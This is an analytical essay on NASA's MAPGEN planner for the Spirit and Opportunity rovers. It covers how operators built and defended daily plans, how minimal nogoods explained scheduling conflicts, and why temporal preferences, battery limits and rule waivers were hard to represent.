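Smith attributed this to the way people used plans. Planning researchers usually assume that someone supplies the goals and preferences at the start and the planner returns the best plan for them. On the rovers, the goals competed and people had stated only some of their preferences. Scientists and engineers worked out what they wanted and reached agreement by comparing options, which they couldn't do with a single finished plan, however good. Smith wanted planners that could revise a plan under instructions such as "keep A, B and C but drop D" and offer several substantively different plans.

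### Trying out alternatives

Operators using MAPGEN could try out alternatives, but they had to compare the results themselves. To see whether the rover could drive for another half hour, an operator could un-plan an observation, lengthen the drive, let the software adjust the other activities and then run the simulation to check the battery. The observation stayed in the hopper, so the operator could put it back if the result was disappointing. The software enforced the constraints throughout, so each trial plan was at least valid on timing. As with dragging, though, reversing a trial did not always restore the plan exactly.

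Users wanted to ask such questions directly. Bresina and colleagues list three that MAPGEN could not answer:

- Which activities would have to go, in order of priority, to allow more work with the arm or a longer drive?
- If a whole panorama does not fit, which parts of it do?
- What would have to be shortened or removed to make room for one more set of pictures?

According to Smith, when a scientist asks why a feasible observation is missing from the plan, the software has to require that observation, plan again, and compare the new plan with the old one to find out what including the observation would sacrifice. A person using MAPGEN could follow the same steps by hand, one question at a time. With dozens of requests and one night, the TAP had time to ask only a few of these questions, and experience probably mattered a great deal in choosing them.

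### Negotiating the requests

The people who would criticise the plan had already argued about what to put in it. In 2004, Today described how the science teams drew up prioritised lists of experiments, which the Science Operations Working Group then had to fit within one day's limits on electricity and data. A program called the Science Activity Planner kept track of both. The rough schedule for Opportunity's sol 47 was well over budget, as Steve Squyres preferred.

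At the group's daily meeting, instrument leads and mission managers sat along three sides of a square, facing large projection screens. Science team members needed to know how much power an instrument used, according to SpaceNews, and the trade-offs were often simple, such as whether to stay at a rock and use another instrument on it or drive on. Parke and Mishkin describe scientists arguing at length for what they hoped to learn, while a documentarian took minutes that anyone on the team could read online.

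They value the meeting mainly for passing on reasons. The TAP and the people who would write the commands heard why the geologists wanted a certain picture. This mattered a few hours later, when something had to be cut from the plan. A TAP who knows that a picture is there to show whether a drive slipped will keep it longer than one who sees only its label and duration.

### Defending the plan and signing it off

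At the approval meeting, the TAP presented the finished plan, and everyone saw which activities remained in it. Scientists and mission specialists criticised the plan, and the meeting was meant to end with acceptance, perhaps after minor changes. Parke and Mishkin's charts show that Mars Pathfinder had also held an activity plan approval meeting, so the practice of making a person answer for the plan predated the automated planner.

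By signing off, a TAP vouched that the plan was valid, and had to be ready to show that it respected the flight rules and energy limits and did what the scientists had asked for. The software could help with much of the first task. But to explain why the drive was in the afternoon, or why one group's observation had been dropped and another's kept, the TAP had to have followed those decisions as they were made. TAPs preferred to build the plan in small steps because inserting requests in groups left them with a reason for each part of it.

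By accepting the plan, the team committed to a set of activities and times. Specialists wrote their sequences to match, so a large change afterwards would have wasted work they had already done. In the first months, the commands still had to be approved at a separate meeting before they were sent to the rover.

By 2009 the team had spread its approvals over several meetings, according to Barrett and colleagues. Scientists and engineers first agreed on the activities. They met again to inspect the schedule, the reports on its validity and a visualisation of the planned driving and arm movements. The team approved the sequences at another meeting before scripts combined them, and did a final inspection after the combined commands passed their tests.

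### From the approved plan to commands

Barrett and colleagues report that, to turn the approved schedule into sequences, an engineer loaded it into an Excel spreadsheet and annotated it by hand. The notes were necessary because the rover also needed commands for things MAPGEN did not model, including housekeeping. A translation program then produced a master sequence and several submaster sequences, which started the sequences for individual activities in the right order.

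The hand annotation proved useful as the rovers aged. Engineers found ways to work around worn parts, and these workarounds often required new commands. The team could add new notes and update the scripts that read them without changing the planner.

Instrument specialists, often working at the institutions that had built the instruments, supplied the observation sequences. The mission kept an archive of every observation sequence that had run on Mars, so the specialists often just chose one and edited it slightly. A person still had to make the choice because several sequences could carry out the same observation, and the right one depended on the angle to the target, the time of day, the lighting and how much the data mattered.

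Planning the drives was the least automatic part. Rover planners used a program called HyperDrive, which showed the rover among the surrounding rocks using stereo images, and wrote the conditional steps in a text editor.

Barrett and colleagues call the process "intensely manual", with people inspecting each new sequence at a low level. In their view, more handwork gives people more chances both to make mistakes and to catch them. Safety therefore never depended on the TAP's signature alone, because a mistake in the plan also had to get past the sequence writers, the simulation and the final inspection before it reached the rover.

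### Changing the plan late

*My first day roving on Mars*, an August 2013 blog post by a trainee TAP on Opportunity, shows how much could still change after the scientists had settled on their goals. The day was supposed to be easy. The scientists consulted the rover planners about two rocks and chose the one that was easier to approach.

The team soon found that a drive of only a couple of metres would drain the battery to a dangerously low level. Opportunity was starting the sol at 80 percent charge because of two long observations the sol before. The planners added a morning nap, during which the rover could collect sunlight, but it was not enough. After several more rounds of changes, the plan kept the battery 0.1 amp-hours above the required minimum.

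Meanwhile, the rover planners had found that Opportunity would have to straddle a small rock on the way to its target. The rock might hit the instrument arm, which hangs slightly low when the rover drives. The group looked at the rock from every side in a 3D simulation. A scientist on the phone asked whether the rover could raise its arm, but the tactical uplink lead rejected the idea as too risky because the arm bobs when the wheels climb. They decided to drive up to the rock, stop, and take better pictures for the next day's team.

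The shift ran two hours longer than usual and ended with a walk-through in which each person called out "check!" to confirm that the plan showed their part correctly. The post mentions only a "bewildering array" of scripts and tools, without specifying which program did what, so it is not evidence for or against MAPGEN. It does show that the tools had to support late changes, because the decisive information that day came from a battery simulation and from people looking at a rock, both after the scientists had agreed on the goal. A valid plan that could be changed was more useful than one that was slightly better by count but had to be rebuilt from scratch.

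### Five years on

By 2009, the team had moved much of its planning out of MAPGEN. Barrett and colleagues at JPL trace the change to the skeleton plan, a spreadsheet that engineers filled in before the scientists made their requests.

An engineer prepared an outline of the plan the day before. The engineer first copied in the radio passes, the direction the rover would face and the solar energy forecast. Next, the engineer selected the template lines that applied to the coming sol, such as those for a drive or a day of remote sensing, and checked the formulas behind the start and end times. Finally, the engineer lengthened or shortened the blocks until the predicted energy balance was acceptable. At the start of the next shift, the scientists saw blocks of time they could fill and a limit on data. If something they needed did not fit, they asked for a new or longer block, and the engineer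 could test its effect on the battery within moments.

Operators could also explore what-if questions with the spreadsheet. It gave them rough answers quickly, before anyone had put work into the details, whereas MAPGEN could give precise answers later. The JPL paper concludes from this that interfaces in general should be as simple as the task allows.

After science planning, the constraints were usually simple too, requiring only that the observations in each block run one after another, and software entered nearly all of them. Once MAPGEN had expanded the activities, operators looked for wrong settings and compared simulated resource use with the limits. If the battery ran too low, they deleted or shortened an observation and moved the others earlier to close the gap. On most days they did little more than inspect the plan. Entering constraints and planning activities together took about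 half an hour.

The chains of constraints made sliding easy, because moving one observation moved its neighbours too, but they made bigger changes awkward. A plan could cover up to three sols, and scientists sometimes wanted to move an observation from one sol to the next. The operator first had to undo the constraints that tied it to its block and to the observations on either side. Barrett and colleagues say that this was possible but difficult, and that people rarely asked for it because of the difficulty and a lack of time.

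This finding is slightly worrying because if scientists stop making a kind of request they know is troublesome, the record will show few such requests and the tool will seem to serve them well. The paper does not report how many good ideas the team gave up this way, and they would have been hard to count. The skeleton plan offered some protection, since it let people move work between sols early on, when doing so took almost no effort.

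### How much the software helped

In 2004, mission staff estimated that MAPGEN had raised the science return by 20 to 40 percent, using Mars Pathfinder as the baseline. Pathfinder is a poor baseline because the comparison cannot separate the planner's effect from those of other changes since 1997. Pathfinder's team worked two shifts instead of three, and its rover was far smaller and stayed close to its lander. Spirit and Opportunity also had new tools for scientists.

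For a better test, two teams could in principle have planned the same sol from the same requests, one with APGEN alone and one with MAPGEN, and a panel of scientists could have compared the plans without knowing which tool each team had used. Bresina and colleagues report no such test. Ai-Chang and colleagues write that engineers could build more complex plans and achieve more science in less time, but they give no measurements. Smith gives no number for the "significant improvement" either.

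The speed figures have the same problem. Bass and colleagues say the daily process became shorter because of better automation, more training and growing expertise, but they do not estimate how much each contributed. They also use "automation" to mean far more than MAPGEN.

The team's long use of MAPGEN is better evidence that it saved work. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* (Bresina and Morris, 2007) reports that the team was still using MAPGEN for both rovers after more than two years, and it was still in the process in 2009, when people had rebuilt much of what surrounded it. Some of this may be inertia, since the mission had made MAPGEN a critical part of its ground system and strictly controlled changes to it. But the team was willing to add one spreadsheet before the planner and another after it, and probably would not have kept the middle step unless it saved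 work. The 2009 account also shows which parts the team kept using: the expansion of requests into low-level activities, the heating and computer times, and the constraints that kept a plan consistent while an operator moved activities.

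## How MAPGEN explained an edit it would not allow

When MAPGEN blocked a move or could not insert a request, it could show the operator a nogood, a set of constraints that could not all hold together. Its nogoods were minimal, so dropping any one constraint from the set would end the conflict. On Spirit and Opportunity, nogoods helped with one part of the job and hardly at all with planning itself, although a list that leaves out thousands of unrelated constraints ought to be very useful to a TAP with an approval meeting coming up.

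### A plan that is 15 minutes short

Suppose activity A can start no earlier than 10:00 and lasts 60 minutes. Activity B follows A, lasts 45 minutes and must end by 11:30. A cannot finish before 11:00, so B cannot finish before 11:45. That is 15 minutes past B's deadline, so the plan is impossible.

In a simple temporal network, such a conflict is always a cycle of constraints with a negative total. Here the cycle runs forward from 10:00 to B's deadline, then back through the activities to 10:00.

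| Step in the cycle | Constraint | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| From 10:00 to the end of B | B must end by 11:30 | +90 |
| From the end of B to its start | B lasts 45 minutes | −45 |
| From the start of B to the end of A | B follows A | 0 |
| From the end of A to its start | A lasts 60 minutes | −60 |
| From the start of A to 10:00 | A starts no earlier than 10:00 | 0 |
| Total | | −15 |

With a deadline of 12:00, the first number would be 120 and the total +15, so the plan would have 15 minutes to spare. To resolve the conflict, someone has to relax at least one of the five constraints in the table, for example by starting A at 9:45 or cutting 15 minutes from one of the activities.

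A computer can find a cycle like this quickly. *Explanations and Recommendations for Temporal Inconsistencies* (Bresina and Morris, 2006) contrasts this with general constraint problems, where extracting a minimal nogood is NP-hard.

In a variation of this example, no scientist asked for B to follow A. Both need the arm, so the planner had to put them in some order, and it put A first. A lasted only 45 minutes then, and B fitted after it. When a scientist later asks for 15 more minutes of A, MAPGEN cannot lengthen it.

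The nogood contains the same five constraints as before and is still correct. But the TAP knows about only four of them, the two times and the two durations, and those four do not conflict. B could run from 9:15 to 10:00, before A starts, without anyone having to give anything up. Unless the list marks "B follows A" as the planner's choice, the TAP may assume that a scientist wanted it and start negotiating over the deadline or the extra 15 minutes.

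### Who used the nogoods

Bresina and colleagues report that TAPs found nogoods useful when editing constraints but did not use them when building or changing a plan. Only the developers used nogoods then, to debug the system.

The difference makes sense because the Constraint Editor held only constraints that people had entered, and these applied to whole activities. It had no flight rules, ordering decisions or low-level steps. Every constraint in its list of conflicts was therefore one a colleague had asked for. During planning, MAPGEN's list could include hundreds of constraints, many of which no person had entered.

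The developers say the clearest lesson they learned from watching the mission was the need for better explanations. They think explaining why an activity would not fit, or would not move any further, would have made TAPs more effective and greatly helped their training. The paper does not report how often TAPs were stuck, but the observation is fairly credible because developers rarely volunteer that users ignored one of their features.

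According to *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020), which describes an explanation tool for the Perseverance rover, MAPGEN did not explicitly indicate why the planner had failed. That statement leaves out the nogoods, but it is roughly accurate about what TAPs got from them during planning.

### Why the lists grew so long

The cycles were long partly because the plan was built in steps. A late request could clash with the order the planner had already chosen for other activities, as with the brushing, the picture and the measurement. In a fuller plan, the cycle could include many earlier ordering decisions.

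Breaking activities into low-level steps made the problem worse. MAPGEN derived the length of a large activity from the steps inside it rather than storing it as a single number, so if the length contributed to a conflict, the nogood included the whole chain of steps.

For example, during the mission a TAP tried to insert a long measurement with the APXS, an X-ray spectrometer on the arm. The nogood needed nine constraints to state how long that measurement takes. They covered moving the arm, switching the instrument on, collecting data for eight hours, switching it off, a final period of almost half an hour, and the links between these steps.

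Each flight rule also took up several entries, because the planner enforced a rule such as "do not switch this instrument on during a radio pass" through its own intermediate intervals, and each interval added links to the chain.

Not all of this detail was necessary for planning. In the APXS case, the nogood had 49 constraints in the mission's own model. When Bresina and Morris removed expansions that existed mainly to help with writing sequences later, 30 were left.

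### Shortening the explanation

In 2005, Bresina and colleagues proposed a way to shorten nogoods. The software would first replace each chain of low-level steps with its total duration. It would then merge runs of durations and daily constraints into single items, because a TAP should already know about those, but keep the ordering decisions visible. On examples from the mission, these two changes typically cut a nogood to a tenth of its length.

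After a tenfold cut, a nogood of 300 constraints would still have 30 items. The developers noticed that much of what remained was chains of ordering decisions that ran through distant parts of the plan and gave the reader no useful information. They suggested replacing each chain with one statement about the activities at its two ends.

Every step of this kind can hide the constraint that the operator needs to see. The developers acknowledged that an item in the summary might be "mystifying", and they wanted operators to be able to open any item and see the constraints inside it. The nogood would then be a hierarchy, with a short summary at the top and the full set of constraints at the bottom.

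Bresina and Morris extended the idea a year later. Their software labels each constraint with its source: the scientists, the planner, the expansion of an activity, or a "pin", a constraint the TAP uses to fix an activity in place. It then merges neighbouring constraints that share a source, which left nine in the APXS case. The paper gives no units for the times, but they make sense as seconds, and the table converts them on that assumption. The table's last row combines the two pins.

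| Constraint | Minimum time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The new APXS measurement starts after the plan starts | 0 | Scientists |
| The new measurement runs from start to end | 8 h 39 min | Expansion |
| An APXS measurement already in the plan starts after the new one ends | 0 | Scientists |
| That measurement runs from start to end | 8 h 11 min | Expansion |
| Work with the Mössbauer spectrometer starts after that | 0 | Scientists |
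| The arm moves and the Mössbauer switches on | 4 min | Expansion |
| The Mössbauer is on before a radio pass begins | 7 min | Planner |
| The plan start and the radio pass are both fixed | −12 h 28 min | Pins |

The activities need 17 hours and 1 minute, but the pins allow only 12 hours and 28 minutes, about four and a half hours too little. This table uses minimum times where the earlier one used maximum times, so an impossible cycle now has a positive total. The mathematics is the same, but Bresina and Morris prefer this form because most of the constraints are naturally minimums and it leads to the simple explanation that there isn't enough time.

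MAPGEN's explanation had two parts. The first was that, to make room for the new measurement, the APXS measurement already in the plan would have to start at least 8 hours and 39 minutes after the plan began. The second was that the APXS measurement could start no later than 4 hours and 7 minutes into the plan, because the planner had put the Mössbauer's switch-on before the radio pass.

The software spelled out the constraints next to the new activity, since they had just come into force. From the rest of the cycle, it named only the planner's orderings, which MAPGEN's screen did not show, and summed up everything else as "science constraints or pins". The reasoning was that TAPs already had the plan in mind and needed to be told only the planner's hidden choices.

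That is sensible for an experienced TAP at the start of a shift but riskier after four hours of changes. The phrase hides the scientists' requirement that the Mössbauer work come after the APXS measurement, and the explanation does not make sense without it. A TAP who had forgotten that requirement would need to expand the summary, and Bresina and Morris describe no way to do so in this version.

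### Recommending a way out

Bresina and Morris also wanted the software to suggest a repair. They concentrated on ordering decisions, because reversing an ordering decision changes the plan without removing anything the scientists had asked for.

MAPGEN had no command for deleting a single ordering decision. An operator could un-plan one of the two activities involved, but the software then added new orderings to keep the remaining activities in sequence. If X ran between A and B, un-planning X left A before B, and the same conflict could return immediately.

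The software therefore had to recommend removing enough activities to leave no incompatible pairs in the nogood. It listed the pairs, replaced each low-level step with the activity it belonged to, and used a quick method to find a small set that included at least one member of every pair. The method never selects more than twice as many activities as necessary.

In the APXS case there were two pairs, the older APXS measurement with the Mössbauer work and the Mössbauer work with the radio pass. The Mössbauer work appears in both, so the advice was short:

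1. Un-plan the Mössbauer work.
2. Insert the new APXS measurement.
3. Put the Mössbauer work back.

It succeeded. The planner put the Mössbauer work after the radio pass and kept every observation. Bresina and Morris write that this made room for both APXS measurements before the pass. By their figures, the two measurements take almost 17 hours and only about 12.5 were available, so the second must have continued through the pass. The model seems to have allowed this, since it did not list an APXS measurement and a radio pass as incompatible.

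The software did not test its advice before showing it, and the advice could fail because fixing one conflict exposed another or because the planner, whose search was incomplete, gave up on the reinsertion. The operator then received a new explanation and could try a more drastic fallback by deleting all the ordering decisions, dragging the activities far enough apart and letting the planner order everything again. If that failed too, somebody probably had to give up an observation, which Bresina and Morris considered a matter for scientific judgement. They decided against fully checking each recommendation in advance, partly to leave the decision to the user and partly because they thought users would learn from working through one conflict at a time.

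The method covers only conflicts that appear as soon as MAPGEN activates a new activity's constraints, which seemed to be a common cause of confusion among TAPs. Other failures cannot be traced to a single cycle. For example, a 40-minute measurement might have to fit between 12:00 and 13:10 without overlapping a fixed radio pass from 12:30 to 12:40. The window is long enough, but the pass leaves only 30 minutes on either side. Placing the measurement before the pass gives one nogood and placing it after gives another, and the TAP needs both to see why the request is impossible. Bresina and Morris thought that software could combine them, but left that for later, along with failures that emerge only after a long search.

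### When a plan has many conflicts

The Constraint Editor showed one nogood, waited for the user to fix it, and then showed the next if there was one. Bresina and colleagues doubted that this was best during planning. If the software had all the nogoods, it might choose the one easiest to understand, or point to a constraint that several of them shared, so that one change would resolve them together.

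The number of nogoods can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Suppose a plan has ten stages, each with two hour-long activities that run in parallel, and a stage can begin only once both activities in the previous stage have ended. The plan needs ten hours but must finish within nine. Each way of picking one activity from every stage gives a separate minimal nogood, so there are 2^10, or 1,024, of them. With twenty stages there would be more than a million. Yet extending the ten-stage plan's deadline by one hour would resolve all of its conflicts.

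Later researchers mostly avoided producing the full list. In *Human-Understandable Explanations of Infeasibility for Resource-Constrained Scheduling Problems*, Lauffer and Topcu use an algorithm that finds some conflicts quickly and keeps searching while time allows. It picks a random subset of the constraints and checks whether they can all be satisfied together. If they can't, it removes constraints until it has a minimal conflict. If they can, it adds constraints until no more will fit, and removing the ones left out is a possible repair. It then skips every subset whose feasibility it can infer from these results.

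The method also lets the user declare some constraints fixed, so that the explanation never lists them as a cause. Lauffer and Topcu, whose work NASA partly funded, illustrate it with an invented schedule for six astronauts on the International Space Station. Six two-hour laboratory tasks, which must run one after another, exactly fill a 12-hour day. If each task takes one minute longer, the schedule runs six minutes over.

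Another option is to suggest repairs without showing the conflicts. The staff-scheduling tool in *Trustworthy and Explainable Decision-Making for Workforce allocation* (2024) finds one minimal set of constraints that, if relaxed, would make the whole problem solvable. The user can accept some of the changes, and the tool then finds a new set for what is left. For the ten-stage plan, the set might contain only the deadline. But a repair does little to explain why the plan failed, and a TAP would be asked about that at an approval meeting.

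### What reached operators

The TAPs had only the raw nogoods. The shortened explanations and the recommendations appeared in a pop-up window in a stand-alone copy of MAPGEN. In 2006, Bresina and Morris were still going through old nogoods from the mission to see how often the recommendations worked. They wanted to run a study with real users but considered it difficult, because there were very few TAPs and they were busy running two rovers.

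They hoped to move the technique into the ground system planned for Curiosity and collect feedback there. In a 2007 article, Bresina and Morris say that lessons from MAPGEN influenced the design of that system, which does not mean that it included their explanations. The Phoenix and Curiosity teams used tools that accepted a flawed plan and listed its violations, so the software less often blocked an operator's edit.

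Much of the more recent research on satellites has yet to reach operators either. *Why Not?* (Khan, 2026) applies minimal nogoods to a scheduler that chooses which images a group of satellites should take. When an operator asks why the scheduler rejected an order, the software forces the order into the schedule. If no schedule can then satisfy all the constraints, the software removes constraints one at a time, keeping only those necessary for the conflict. If the order would fit, it reports which other orders would have to be dropped.

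Khan's test used three radar satellites and one ground station in Svalbard, in the Arctic, which two of the satellites could never reach. Seven of ten orders were impossible, and their nogoods averaged 2.1 constraints. Three of the seven were impossible because two satellites could not send the image down and the third had no room to store it. In all three cases, a simpler program that looked at each opportunity separately reported only the missing ground contact. An operator who arranged a contact would have solved the problem, but would not have known that extra storage would also have solved it.

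The short nogoods are encouraging, but the comparison is unfair to MAPGEN because Khan's test model had 110 constraints and no chains of low-level steps, whereas a rover plan could have thousands of activities. Khan, who works for the company Serana AI, also reports perfect scores for correctness, but notes that the algorithm largely guarantees them. The method was slow in larger synthetic tests, taking 14 minutes to explain all the rejected orders when there were 200 orders in total. Khan says studies with mission operators are still needed. *Explainable AI in satellite scheduling*, a University of Strathclyde thesis awarded in February 2026, scores its generated explanations for accuracy, comprehension and language quality, and its abstract mentions no trial with operators.

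The best evidence from people who had to use such explanations comes from crewed spaceflight. *Facilitating Crew-Computer Collaboration During Mixed-Initiative Space Mission Planning* (Zheng, Shelat and Marquez, 2023) describes Playbook, a NASA Ames tool that lets astronauts rearrange their own day. One crew member on the International Space Station tried to fix a tangled series of violations and could not, partly, she said, because she did not understand why the constraints were there. Playbook did not show the constraints' details at the time.

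Her difficulty goes beyond what a nogood can explain. A nogood shows which constraints conflict, and sometimes who added them, but not why B has to follow A or what would happen if the rule were broken. On the rover missions, TAPs got those reasons from the science meeting.

Playbook's team then ran a laboratory experiment on different types of constraint. They concluded that the tool had to identify and explain constraints and violations clearly, and that people could not plan well from completely abstract cues alone. The second finding is a reason to be careful when shortening a nogood. Playbook now describes each violation in plain language and shades the times when an activity would break a rule. It also suggests repairs, but makes them only if the user triggers them.

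With little training, crews on practice missions on Earth have used the tool to make plans without violations. Zheng and colleagues develop the tool themselves, and those crews may have faced easier constraints than the astronaut did. In 2023 the developers were still measuring whether the new features saved time and prevented errors.

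## Preferences, energy and rule exceptions that MAPGEN could not represent

A nogood can list only constraints that are in the software, and TAPs had to account for much else themselves. MAPGEN stored each request as an activity with a priority and hard limits on its timing. It did not record which of the allowed times the scientists preferred, its planner did not model the battery, and it could not waive a rule for one sol. Its description of the rover was also sometimes out of date.

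### Allowed times and preferred times

Bresina and colleagues point out that scientists could require three images of the atmosphere to be at least 30 minutes and at most six hours apart, but could not ask for the widest possible spacing. Images at 12:00, 12:30 and 13:00 satisfied the constraint just as well as images at 9:00, 12:00 and 15:00. In another of their examples, a spectrometer reading had to take place between 10:00 and 15:00, ideally as close to noon as possible, but scientists could enter only the time window.

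A constraint in a simple temporal network is either satisfied or broken, so all allowed times count as equally good. The reference schedule could record noon as the preferred time for the spectrometer reading, but it could not record a preferred gap between images.

Scientists told the TAPs some of their preferences in person, and a TAP with time to spare adjusted the plan by hand to satisfy them (Bresina, Khatib and McGann, 2006, *Mission Operations Planning with Preferences*). The operator could also tighten a hard constraint step by step. For example, the operator could require an hour between images, then two hours, then three, until no schedule was possible, and then go back one step. The developers considered this too slow and too primitive. It also left an unnecessarily tight limit in the plan, which could make a later request fail.

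In a research version of the Constraint Editor, the developers let users add a "sweet spot" to a constraint, meaning an interval of best times within the allowed window. A time in the sweet spot scores 1, and the score falls in a straight line on either side. If the best time for the spectrometer reading is 12:00 and the score reaches zero at 10:00 and 15:00, readings at 11:00 and 13:30 both score 0.5. Users could also score the gap between two activities this way, which the atmospheric images needed.

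### Combining preferences that compete

Once several activities have scores, the software needs a rule for comparing whole schedules. The table gives made-up scores for three schedules of the same observations.

| Schedule | Panorama | Spectrometer reading | Atmospheric images | Lowest score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
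| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.9 |

Weakest-link optimisation judges a schedule by its lowest score. It rejects A and cannot choose between B and C, although C is plainly better.

Pareto optimisation rejects a schedule if another is at least as good on every preference and better on at least one. It therefore rejects B in favour of C, but keeps both A and C because A has the better spectrometer reading and C the better panorama.

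Utilitarian optimisation adds up the scores and picks A.

Stratified egalitarian optimisation picks schedule C. In *Strategies for Global Optimization of Temporal Preferences*, Morris, Morris and colleagues explain the method with a poverty line. One schedule beats another if, for some line, it raises at least one score below the line, lowers no other score below it, and pushes no score from above the line to below it. With the line at 0.5, changing from A to C raises the panorama's score from 0.4 to 0.5. The spectrometer reading's score drops from 0.9 to 0.5 but does not fall below the line.

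Whether A or C is the better plan depends on the science. A accomplishes more in the sol if a panorama that scores 0.4 is still usable, but C is better if long shadows would spoil the panorama.

Adding scores can fail to space the atmospheric images evenly. Suppose the first image is at 9:00 and the last at 15:00, and each gap scores one point per hour. The total is six wherever the middle image goes, so 9:30 is as good as noon. The weakest-link rule chooses noon because that makes the shorter gap as long as possible. Adding scores would also choose noon if every gap of three hours or more scored the same, because extra time in one gap could then not make up for a short one.

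In *Optimizing Temporal Preferences*, Khatib, Morris and Morris use a similar example to show a limitation of the weakest-link rule. Two neighbouring gaps must add up to 10 time units, and longer gaps are better. A third gap elsewhere is fixed at 1 unit. Because that gap is always the weakest link, the rule cannot distinguish between ways of dividing the 10 units. Their improved method sets the fixed gap aside and applies the rule again to the rest, which gives gaps of 5 and 5. It excludes gaps of 2 and 8, although these are also Pareto optimal. Morris and colleagues later proved that this repeated procedure finds exactly the stratified egalitarian schedules.

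The procedure is fast because it turns preferences back into ordinary constraints. The software picks a score, say 0.5, and keeps only the times that score at least that much. This leaves a simple temporal network, which the software can check quickly. If a schedule exists, it tries a higher score, and otherwise a lower one, until it finds the highest score at which all the preferences can be met together. The procedure requires the times at or above any chosen score to form one unbroken interval. A preference for early morning or evening over midday breaks this condition, and an instrument that works best in the cold might well need such a preference.

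In 2002, Khatib and her co-authors thought that adding up the scores would lose this speed. Two years later, Morris and colleagues showed that it need not. If the graph of each score consists of straight segments and never bends upwards, as with sweet spots, the problem becomes a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that can be solved quickly.

### Testing preferences on invented problems

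MAPGEN had to respond quickly, so the developers wanted to know whether optimising preferences would slow it down too much. In the 2006 study, Bresina and colleagues built a simplified copy of its planner, because the real one was not configurable enough for a controlled test. They tested the copy on 500 invented problems, each with 40 sampling activities to fit between 10:00 and 16:00. The activities had random lengths, priorities, ordering constraints and sweet spots.

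One version of the planner took the activities in random order and another took them by priority. A third also computed an ideal schedule from the preferences beforehand and tried to stay close to it. After each run, linear programming picked the best times that the finished plan allowed.

Both ways of using preferences helped when activities were short, but they helped far less once the longest activities reached 1,500 (presumably seconds, or 25 minutes). Forty activities averaging 13 minutes need almost nine hours if they cannot overlap, and only six hours were available, so the planner had little room to optimise. The final linear program increased computing time by 41 percent on average.

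This result is awkward for a mission that deliberately requested more activities than would fit. The problem may have been less serious than it looks, because energy and data storage on Mars usually ran out before time did, and a plan short of energy can still have room to move activities around. However, the study compared the optimised schedule with the average of random schedules drawn from the same flexible plan. MAPGEN's operators saw a schedule close to their own preferred times, which would probably have scored better than a random one, so the true gain from the last step was probably smaller.

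Linear programming is also used only after the planner has decided which of two incompatible activities goes first, and a poor choice can rule out the best times. *Temporal Preference Optimization as Weighted Constraint Satisfaction* presents an algorithm that finds the highest total score before these choices are made. Even so, Smith (2012) found in *Planning as an Iterative Process* that planning researchers had done little work on preferences about time.

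### Why the battery needed a fixed schedule

Each constraint in MAPGEN's simple temporal network limits the time between two events. The battery's charge at 17:00, however, depends on everything the rover has done since morning, how much sunlight has reached its panels, and how cold its hardware has been, since colder parts need more heating. The charge also stops rising once the battery is full. The network could not represent this running total, so operators could check the battery only by simulating a fixed schedule in APGEN.

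Because the battery has a maximum charge, the timing of an activity matters a great deal. In an invented example, a battery that holds 100 units has 90 at 11:00. Until 13:00, the solar panels produce 20 units an hour more than the rover needs to keep running, and after that they produce just enough. If the rover does nothing, the battery is full by 11:30 and the next 30 units of surplus energy are wasted. A measurement that uses 30 units at a steady rate between 11:30 and 13:00 draws only on that surplus, so the battery is still full in the afternoon. If the rover takes the same measurement at 15:00 instead, the battery drops to 70.

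If the team wants at least 80 units left for the night, the noon schedule is acceptable and the afternoon one is not, but the same flexible plan can allow both. An operator could drag the measurement from noon to the afternoon without breaking a timing constraint, and would see the effect on the battery only by running another simulation. The developers note that the battery must never fall below a minimum, but that people also prefer it to end the plan with more than that.

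Scientists had one crude way to steer activities towards the sunlight. They could set every request's reference time to the peak of solar power. The planner was designed to keep activities near their reference times, so it would cluster the plan around the middle of the sol. This method did not account for whether the battery was already full, and it pulled atmospheric images together when the scientists wanted them apart.

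Automatic repair of an energy shortfall made little progress. The TAP had to shorten, move or remove something and simulate again. A simple program could drop the lowest-priority activities until the shortfall disappeared, but in the example it might drop the noon measurement, which would leave the battery just as low at night.

Smith explains why research on automated planning was not much help. Much of the work on choosing among too many goals gives each goal a reward and each action a cost, and looks for the plan whose total reward most exceeds its total cost. This works if rewards and costs can be measured on the same scale. The value of energy on a rover varies, since 30 units can be worthless at noon but decide at night whether the rover is safe. Smith wanted researchers to take on problems with real limits on energy and data storage, and he doubted that existing search methods would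 carry over easily. The 2006 test of preferences had left energy out.

### Working through broken plans and waived rules

MAPGEN required the plan to be consistent at all times. This was a nuisance when operators rearranged activities, and a more serious problem when the mission wanted the final plan to break a rule. Aghevli and colleagues write that people could authorise exceptions to operating rules while negotiating a plan, and that the mission might change or relax a rule for special circumstances partway through the night's work.

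Engineers might agree within a minute that an instrument can stay on during a radio pass on a particular sol, although the rules normally forbid it. The planner would still keep the two activities apart. A super-move would not help, because it lifted only the planner's own ordering decisions.

Bresina and colleagues considered two solutions. One was to isolate the part of the plan that broke a constraint, so that an overlap at noon would not stop the software from adjusting the evening's pictures. This is difficult when the overlapping activities are linked to the rest of the plan. If a picture has to follow the drive and the drive's scheduled time breaks a constraint, the software must have some way to decide when the picture can start.

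The other solution was the switch for turning rules off and on, which the developers had designed but never built. During operations, the mission's strict control of software changes often kept them from fixing the shortcomings they saw. Later NASA Ames tools included such a switch. Switching off a whole rule is risky because the software would also stop catching accidental breaches elsewhere in the plan. Waiving the rule for one pair of activities would be safer.

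Some rules might work better as strong preferences. Khatib and colleagues mention limits on how long a camera on an Earth-orbiting satellite may stay on, which protect it from wear and heat. Operators might reasonably exceed such a limit to photograph an erupting volcano, and a planner could then aim to stay as close to it as possible. This approach suits gradual wear much better than it suits a rule against moving a rover's arm during a drive. If the software adds up scores, enough good pictures could outweigh breaking the arm rule, which nobody would want.

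The developers do not say how TAPs got an authorised exception through MAPGEN. Engineers added notes and commands by hand after the plan left MAPGEN, so they may have added some exceptions then.

### A model written by hand

Some problems came from errors in the planner's model rather than from waived rules. Mission staff kept an official list of everything the rover could do, called the activity dictionary. Aghevli and colleagues report that a planning expert wrote EUROPA's description of the same activities by hand, and that the developers of many other tools also wrote their own by hand. The expert's version was as efficient as possible, but it often did not match the dictionary or the other tools.

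MAPGEN contained two descriptions of the rover, one in APGEN and one in EUROPA. APGEN's description had procedures for calculating effects such as battery drain, while EUROPA's specified which activities could overlap and which conditions each one needed.

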